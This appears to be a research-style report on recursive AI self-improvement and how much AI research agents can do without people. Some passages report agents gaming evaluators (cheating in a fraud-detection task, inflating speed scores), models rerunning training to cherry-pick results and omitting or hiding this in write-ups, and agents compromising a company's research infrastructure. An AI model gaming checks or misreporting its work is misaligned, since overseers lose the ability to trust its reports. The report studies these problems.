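Several later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. This comes closer to measuring the ability to improve. If one agent scores 45% but its descendants average 40%, and another scores 40% but its descendants average 48%, the second is better to build on. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds.

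These systems still follow a procedure that people wrote. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) found in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that self-improving agents relied mostly on fixed loops designed by people, and argued that such loops adapt poorly to new tasks. In the DGM, for example, a fixed routine turns test results into instructions for the next edit. This routine works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code, whereas getting better at judging research papers may not improve an agent's ability to edit its code.

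*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. In several runs, the rewriting part gave itself a long-term memory and a way to track scores. In one set of notes, the program recorded that an earlier version judged papers accurately but rejected too many, and that a later one was more balanced, and it proposed combining their strengths. It later noted that a correction had gone too far, causing the agent to accept 94% of papers. It then rewrote the agent's instructions to add explicit criteria for rejecting papers.

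To find out whether hyperagents had become better at improving, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They measured:

imp@50 = (test score of the best new agent after 50 rounds) − (test score of the starting agent)

The rewriting part stayed fixed during these rounds, so the measure reflects what that part had learned beforehand. The table gives the median of five runs. A score of 1 would mean that the agent's grades always matched those of human experts.

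| What the researchers carried over from earlier tasks | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A DGM agent, from a version that people had adapted to those tasks | 0 |
| Only the part of a hyperagent that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the part that rewrites the program | 0.62 |
| The whole hyperagent | 0.63 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a system can learn to make better improvements and use that skill on a different kind of task. The size of the gain is misleading, though, because every starting agent scored about zero. The agent that began with nothing scored that low because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The successful hyperagents' changes included fixing a simple problem that the others failed to fix in 50 rounds.

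The advantage also almost disappeared in a longer experiment, in which the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 rounds. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experience probably saved time, but there is no good evidence that it let the agents reach a higher level. *Hyperagents* concludes that self-accelerating improvement has not yet been established.

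### Improving training code, weights and research agents

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves programs other than its own scaffold. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. According to the survey, AlphaEvolve found faster code for multiplying matrices, better ways to schedule work in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Multiplying matrices is most of the computation in training a neural network, and Google used the faster code to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

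This is a real but indirect feedback loop. Faster training lets a company build the same model sooner or a larger one for the same money, but it doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding faster code. People also choose which programs such a system works on. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code AI should improve.

SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2025, changes a model's weights. The model reads a new passage and writes training material based on it, such as a list of the passage's implications. Software trains the model on that material, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers, so the model gets better at one step of its own improvement. People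 designed the training method and the questions. Repeated updates can make the model forget what it learned earlier.

The company Weco built AIDE², in which an outer agent improves an inner agent by rewriting its scaffold. The inner agent does AI research tasks, such as training a model to make better predictions, and sees a public score for each attempt. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average of a second set of scores, on data the inner agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget, so none can win by using more computing power.

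According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the inner agent in eight days, and the system kept seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The original inner agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also sends the model much shorter prompts, so the same money pays for more attempts.

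The 0.778 figure is probably a little too high because the system picked the best of many noisy scores. The results on four outside benchmarks are better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set.

Weco calls the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the version the next round edits. But in the main run the human-built agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) denies that such two-agent systems are *self*-improving, because improving one agent doesn't help the other make further improvements.

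Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test, in which an improved agent from partway through the main run took over as the editor. In three runs of 50 steps, the agent reached an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built editor. It got close to its final score in about half as many steps, but three runs are too few to rule out luck.

The last column of this table decides which systems are recursive:

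| System | Part changed | Evaluator | Part fixed | Gain | Did later rounds get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Scaffold | Coding tests | Weights, tests, archive rules | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Yes, in coding |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the improvement procedure | Known answers and a robot simulator | Weights, tasks, choice of parents | 0 to 0.71 at predicting which papers a conference accepts, after a format failure | Yes, but continued gains are unproven |
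| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including training code | Automatic scoring | Objectives that people set | Faster training code | Not shown |
| SEAL | Weights | Questions about new text | Training method, questions | Better recall of new text | Only at writing training material |
| AIDE² | Inner agent's scaffold | Hidden scores | Weights, outer agent | 0.703 to 0.778 | Inconclusive |

The DGM and Hyperagents are recursive in a narrow sense, and SEAL is partly so. AlphaEvolve and AIDE² have improved AI systems or the code behind them without showing that the system making the improvements got better.

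### Gaming the evaluator

A self-improving system gets better at whatever its evaluator rewards, which may differ from what its developers want. Weco measured this in a fraud-detection experiment, which it presented at an AI Engineer conference (2026). An agent had to write a program that learned from one set of transactions and then did well on another. In one version of the task, a single function received both sets, and the agent's best programs contained 13 cases of cheating in 18 runs, such as calculating figures for each user from both sets. In the other version, the program had to finish learning before it received the second set, and there were no cases of cheating in 18 runs.

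This suggests that restricting what an agent can reach is an effective defence, though it works only against routes the developers have thought of. Limiting how often agents can check their scores is another option, but Anthropic found that this suppressed gaming only when the limits were very strict.

Weco also tested whether AIDE² had made its inner agent more likely to cheat. The agents wrote small programs for graphics chips and saw how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent gamed the score in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final agent still did so in 12 (32%), compared with 15 (39%) for the human-built one. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging because the loop had never measured gaming, but the gap between 12 and 15 could easily be chance.

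A self-modifying system can sometimes detect that its internal score is misleading. A-Evolve-Training found that some changes raised its internal score to record highs without raising its score on an outside test, and it began to treat very high internal scores as a warning. It could do this only because it had the outside test for comparison.

### Gains that do not transfer

An agent can also get better at its tests without cheating, yet improve little at anything else. The DGM agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the one that evolved on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the initial agent and 50% for the one that evolved on SWE-bench. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, so they may not teach an agent to find its way around a large project.

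A failure to transfer the ability to improve is more serious for RSI. The adapted DGM had made good progress on judging papers and training simulated robots, but its agents made none on grading mathematics. People had supplied the adaptations that made it work on the earlier tasks, and those adaptations didn't help with the new one.

### Plateaus

Loops that rely on a model's own judgment can stall within a few rounds. In the Mirror Loop study, which the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them adding new information again.

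An outside evaluator that never changes can only postpone the problem. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

Noise can stop progress well before that point. If two versions of an agent each solve about half of *n* tasks, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

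SE = √(0.5 / *n*)

With 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is about 9 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points would be too small to detect reliably. The researchers would need about 5,000 tasks to make that gain twice the standard error. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, but testing is already the most expensive part of a system like AIDE². As the easy improvements run out, the remaining ones get smaller and each takes more testing to detect.

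Training loops can lose their gains as well as stall. The survey cites a study by Lin in which a model's success rate at coding rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the evaluator marked every answer correctly. A stable loop therefore needs more than a good evaluator.

The Cambridge team and its collaborators try to avoid plateaus by letting the evaluator change along with the agents. This should keep the tests hard enough to be useful, but the evaluator may now share the agents' mistakes. When a model writes both a program and its tests, for example, it may make the same mistake in both, and the program will pass. An evaluator that changes with the agents still needs to be checked against something outside the loop.

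## How much AI research AI systems can do without people

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors start work only after people have chosen a problem and built an evaluator. Researchers at an AI company have to do both of those jobs and run the experiments.

Suppose a team notices that its model loses track of instructions in long conversations. The work has five stages:

1. *Choosing a problem*: someone decides that this fault deserves a month of work and that a dozen others don't.
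2. *Designing experiments*: someone guesses at a cause, proposes a change to the training and works out which comparison would test it.
3. *Running them*: someone writes the code, starts the training runs and fixes whatever crashes.
4. *Judging results*: someone decides whether a gain of 2 points is real, and whether to continue or give up.
5. *Deciding what to scale*: someone commits the company to using the change in its next large model, where a mistake costs far more than a failed experiment.

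Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and the stages can be divided further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far AI already automates each one.

### Running experiments

AI companies have handed over more of the coding to AI than of any other stage of research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its Claude Code agent in February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

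These figures measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

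The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, then ask Claude for a ten-line fix. The engineer did most of the work, but all ten lines count as Claude's.

An agent's success rate on whole jobs is more informative. Anthropic has a Claude model review coding sessions and count each one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

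Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The speed-ups look more dramatic than they are because they multiply. Two changes that each double the speed make the code 4 times as fast, and six make it 64 times as fast. The best model therefore found the equivalent of nearly six doublings, while the person found two in a working day and might have found more in a week. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same speed-up in real training. The result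 is still strong evidence that models have become better than people at this kind of task, where the goal is clear and speed is easy to measure.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that month, reports that the company reached the goal by its own measurements. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

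By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, so an agent that makes no progress all day adds as much to it as one that solves a problem. Use varied widely among researchers, with the median using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices and the top tenth using more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

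The words "under human direction" matter in OpenAI's definition. In the six months before the September study, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed with no help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

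| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Unaided success in March 2026 | Unaided success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. So OpenAI's intern still fails at most day-long jobs without help, which is consistent with the September announcement but makes it sound less impressive.

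### How delegation affects the success rate

The published figure probably overstates how much of the work agents could do if people handed over everything, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and presumably avoid the ones they expect to go wrong. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of two to four hours and hands over 50. The agents finish 23, or 46%. If they would have finished only 5 of the other 50, their success rate on all 100 tasks would be 28%.

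The effect on the trend is less clear. As agents improve, people trust them with harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, so agents may have improved more than the rise from 23% to 46% suggests. But researchers also learn which requests suit an agent and how to word them, which would raise the rate without any improvement in the agents.

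Outside researchers can avoid the problem by setting the tasks themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers by other researchers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data for a model that makes predictions from tables have changed in character.

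Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing credits and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent worked out the cause and fixed it. People repaired a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did none of the engineering. Of the eleven collaborators on the team who gave a prediction, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

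### Designing experiments

The best evidence that agents can design experiments comes from a project at Anthropic on *weak-to-strong supervision*. The question is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The project measured success as:

share of the gap recovered = (*S* − *S*<sub>weak</sub>) / (*S*<sub>strong</sub> − *S*<sub>weak</sub>)

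*S*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak supervisor's own score, *S*<sub>strong</sub> is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's score when it learns only from the weak supervisor. Two researchers working for about a week recovered about 23% of the gap between *S*<sub>weak</sub> and *S*<sub>strong</sub>, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. If *S*<sub>weak</sub> were 60% and *S*<sub>strong</sub> were 80%, *S* would be about 65% for the researchers and just over 79% for the agents.

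The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. They worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 worth of computing. If the two researchers worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents had ten times as many hours as they did. This difference makes the result weaker as a comparison of skill, but a company that wants an answer can pay for the extra hours.

More seriously, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic describes the work as an open-ended research project that Claude ran from end to end, but Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a task that a program can verify, alongside speeding up training code. Both descriptions are partly right. The agents designed every experiment, but they could tell which ones had worked from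 a single number, which researchers don't have when they don't know whether they are asking the right question.

Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to that situation. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time at moments chosen because the researcher was about to take a detour. When the researcher's next move was already strong, models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

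The 64% is hard to interpret without the 20%. An adviser who knew nothing about AI could always recommend something different from what the researcher was about to do. This advice would often look wise at moments picked because the researcher was about to go wrong, but the other moments would show how much damage it could do. Claude plainly knows more than this adviser, but a person who let the model decide everything would also have to accept its choices when their own were good.

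We can calculate how often a researcher would have to go wrong before it paid to let the model take over. If *q* is the share of decisions at which the person is about to go wrong, the model's suggestion is better overall when:

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.5

This requires *q* to be above about 68%. Few working researchers are wrong that often. The model may still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

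A Claude model judged the suggestions, and Anthropic ran the second set to check whether this judge was biased. The 20% is evidence that it didn't simply favour suggestions from other Claude models, because it would then have favoured them in the second set too.

A harder test is to invent a whole method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to find a new way to train a model after pretraining, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes and comes from a recent paper that neither model had seen. It measured how much of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method the two models could match.

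GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from steps outside the rules of the task. The researchers lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for both, and the model seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

SDPO set a high standard because people published it after it worked, whereas most ideas that fail are never published. A good researcher with the same computing budget might well have failed to find something equally effective, but Epoch AI did not test this. The experiment also covered only one technique. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so the model's failure may be weak evidence of what the company's own staff can get from its models.

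But later runs suggest that a lack of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both still fell short of its result. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short of the original score even when given the text of the paper. An agent with the right idea may therefore still drop it after a few bad results because it misjudges what they mean.

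### Judging results

Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the two NeurIPS submissions to review the agents' papers as they would for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections.

The authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents gave up on good directions too quickly. The one working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring, including a comparison of three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when it had some basic positive results from the first method and had ignored the other two. The one working on tables considered six approaches and used small tests to rule them all out within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that what it had been looking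 for did not exist.

Failing one small test is a poor reason to drop an idea. If a test detects a working idea only 40% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will throw away 60% of the ideas that work. A good researcher would ask how likely the test was to succeed if the idea were right. The agents also tended to start with their most ambitious idea, so dropping ideas after one failure left them with the least interesting one.

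Both agents could have known that something was wrong. Each could send drafts to a separate copy of the model, which reviewed them without seeing how the work had gone. Across fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that nothing would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool they consulted.

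So models may be better at criticising research than at acting on the criticism. If AI reviewers can reliably distinguish good research from bad, developers could use their reviews as a reward in training, and agents might improve quickly. We can't tell from the experiment whether AI reviewers can make that distinction, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

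The agents misjudged their resources too. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent used up its budget in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and its draft again made no new contribution.

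This study calls for caution. It covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and co-authored the study. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. Newer models have since replaced the ones the team tested. But the agents' papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which is hard to blame on reviewer bias. The team's collaborators, not all of whom shared its doubts, had put the agents' chance of earning at least a weak acceptance at a median of only 30%.

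More worryingly, Owen and Bye found that both models in the SDPO experiment repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true level, so a useless method can look like an improvement. The models' reasoning shows that they were aware of this. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns at all. A person therefore had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent do the research.

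Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found no significant cases. Their agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported an honest negative result in one of them, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. One likely explanation is that agents can report a failure in a paper, while in Epoch AI's task they had to aim for a higher score.

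The weakness at this stage also affects the companies' own statistics. Anthropic uses Claude to decide whether a coding session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how often its agents succeed. OpenAI's September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for a bug, which is either fixed or not, but it probably excludes many of the tasks where judging the result is the hard part.

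### Choosing problems and deciding what to scale

None of these trials tested whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem. Anthropic picked the weak-to-strong question, Epoch AI asked for a new training method, and NeurIPS researchers wrote the questions for Kirgis and colleagues. Most evidence about this stage comes from how companies use their agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share in August 2026, although every category had grown since January. This measure may understate the agents' influence, because recommending that a project be dropped takes far fewer words than writing the code for one. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude is far behind the company's staff at choosing goals.

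There is some evidence that agents can help with planning. Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65% of the requirements on average. That average also covers quite different work, such as graphic design, so it is weak evidence about planning in particular. An agent that can write a good plan for a project may still be unable to judge whether the project is worth a year of work.

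This choice matters more now that experiments take less of people's time. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. When running an experiment took a week of someone's time, that alone ruled out many weak ideas that somebody now has to reject.

People also decide what to scale, as OpenAI's September study shows. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted work on that model to more secure environments. Within a week, the computing power used for models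 of Astra's class fell by a further 59%, and researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

Decisions like these depend on safety, money and competition as well as science. A company might have people make them even if an agent could make them well, so the absence of agents at this stage is only weak evidence that they lack the ability. The weak-to-strong project gives a more direct reason to doubt their ability, because the agents recovered 97% of the gap but putting their method straight into a production model would have given disappointing results.

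### What this means for the claim that AI does not improve itself

The table estimates how much of each stage agents can do without people.

| Stage | What agents do without people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Very little | Planning is a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI, and people chose the problem in every trial |
| Designing experiments | A great deal if a score shows what works, much less otherwise | 97% of the gap in the weak-to-strong project, but no more than 15% of SDPO's gain |
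| Running experiments | Most of the work, though people often still step in | More than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and 46% unaided success on tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI |
| Judging results | Useful criticism, but no verdict that people can rely on | Inflated write-ups in the SDPO experiment, and two rejected papers |
| Deciding what to scale | Apparently nothing | OpenAI states that people decide |

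The claim is false if it means that AI plays no real part in making better AI. Models write most of the code at one company that develops them and monitor training runs at another. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks.

The evidence supports the claim if it means that AI can't yet improve itself without people. No company report or trial has shown an agent that chose a problem, solved it, judged the solution correctly and built it into the next leading model.

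The claim is weakest for work that a program can score. When the goal is to make training code faster, a timer can measure success, and a person only has to set that goal. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the NeurIPS experiment, two members of the team expect quick progress on such tasks but doubt that it will lead to broad self-improvement. The paper itself is more cautious and acknowledges that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from raising well-defined scores, the failures in judgment matter less than they seem to.

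Agents can speed up researchers without replacing them, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is compatible with these failures.

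## Whether gains in AI would feed further gains

Even if agents overcame these weaknesses and did all of an AI company's research, progress might not accelerate, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling makes the automated researchers 1.5 times as productive, progress slows, and the next two doublings take 16 and about 21 months. If each doubling makes them 2.5 times as productive, progress speeds up, and the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months.

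An automated company can also run short of something its researchers can't invent, such as chips for experiments. Whether AI progress will feed on itself therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, and the share of work that machines do is only a rough guide to that.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Economists measure the strength of such effects with *elasticities*. The elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is the percentage by which *Y* changes when *X* rises by 1% and everything else stays the same:

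ε<sub>*Y*,*X*</sub> = ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X*

If a bakery with 1% more ovens bakes 0.5% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to ovens is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to three quantities. *Algorithmic efficiency*, *A*, is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. It has risen a great deal: the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Discovery*, written *Ȧ*, is the rate at which researchers raise *A*. *Capability*, *C*, is what the resulting models can do. With the number of people and the amount of computing power fixed, progress in *A* accelerates if:

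ε<sub>*Ȧ*,*A*</sub> + ε<sub>*Ȧ*,*C*</sub> × ε<sub>*C*,*A*</sub> > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It falls below 1 when ideas get harder to find, and it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The product is the effect of the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make better models, which then find better algorithms.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of *A* is *Ȧ*/*A*. If *A* rises by 1% and discovery rises by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls. Here are two invented cases:

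| | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of efficiency on discovery | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of capability on discovery | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12 |
| Growth rate each time efficiency doubles | Falls by 13% | Rises by 9% |

In the weak case AI really is helping to improve AI, but progress fizzles out unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

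Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a system stays above it. If AI speeds up only some of the calculations involved in training a model, the others soon limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law implies. Some code also has a natural limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, so they expect "growth spurts" that may not last.

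They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could improve ever faster at optimising AI while its ability to run a hospital or manage a building site improved at an ordinary pace.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by a different route. The central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each patient infects:

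*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that potential increase that remains after testing, review and training and reaches the next model. σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability advances. A small gain produces a larger one in the next development cycle if *R* is above 1, but the effect dies away if *R* is below 1.

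For the invented cases above, σ is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The weak loop gives 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and the strong one gives 0.72 / 0.6, or 1.2. The two conditions give the same result in both cases because they are the same inequality rearranged.

But dividing the problem up this way shows things that a single total does not. If only three quarters of the AI's contribution in the strong case got through review and into the next model, *R* would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. A backlog of unreviewed code could therefore keep the feedback from sustaining itself, even if the models are good enough.

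The time between one model and its successor also limits how fast gains can multiply. If *R* is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.2², or 1.44, in a year, however much research the company does.

Burtsev's model also allows for several companies. Suppose each unit of progress at one company leads to 0.7 more units there and 0.4 at a rival that copies its methods, and progress at the rival has the same effects in return. Neither company would pass the threshold alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which a study of a single company could miss.

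The formula does not include the ordinary pace of research. Hiring more people speeds up progress but also uses up easy ideas faster, and in this model the two effects cancel. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A company that spends heavily could improve its models very quickly with *R* at 0.7, and one whose *R* had just passed 1 might look no different from its competitors. The paper's numerical scenarios are illustrations, not estimates of *R* for any real laboratory.

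### How close the feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues did try to estimate where AI stands. They rearranged their condition into three factors that are easier to match with data:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They calculated the *return to research* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency had roughly tripled each year, and so had the inputs, staff and computing power, so the return was about 1.

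The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. Using that figure for algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm helps a model exactly as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute.

The condition is then 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, where *e* is the effect of capability on research effort. So *e* must exceed 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

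To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start and, by the end, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. That works out to about 9% a point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09.

So the feedback appears to be a little over half as strong as it would need to be. The gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, though, as changing them one at a time shows:

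| What changes | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year instead of threefold | 23% | 9% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |

The tenfold figure is an estimate for the whole process of building a model, published in a 2026 article by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Using it would reverse the conclusion. The fivefold figure is invented, but there is reason to suspect that inputs are growing faster than they used to. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

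The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Staff reported it for Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the points. It also measures how much more people thought they produced, and research depends on more than people's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal reading would mean the company would be as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings, which the essay considers very unlikely. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that a survey of this kind provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

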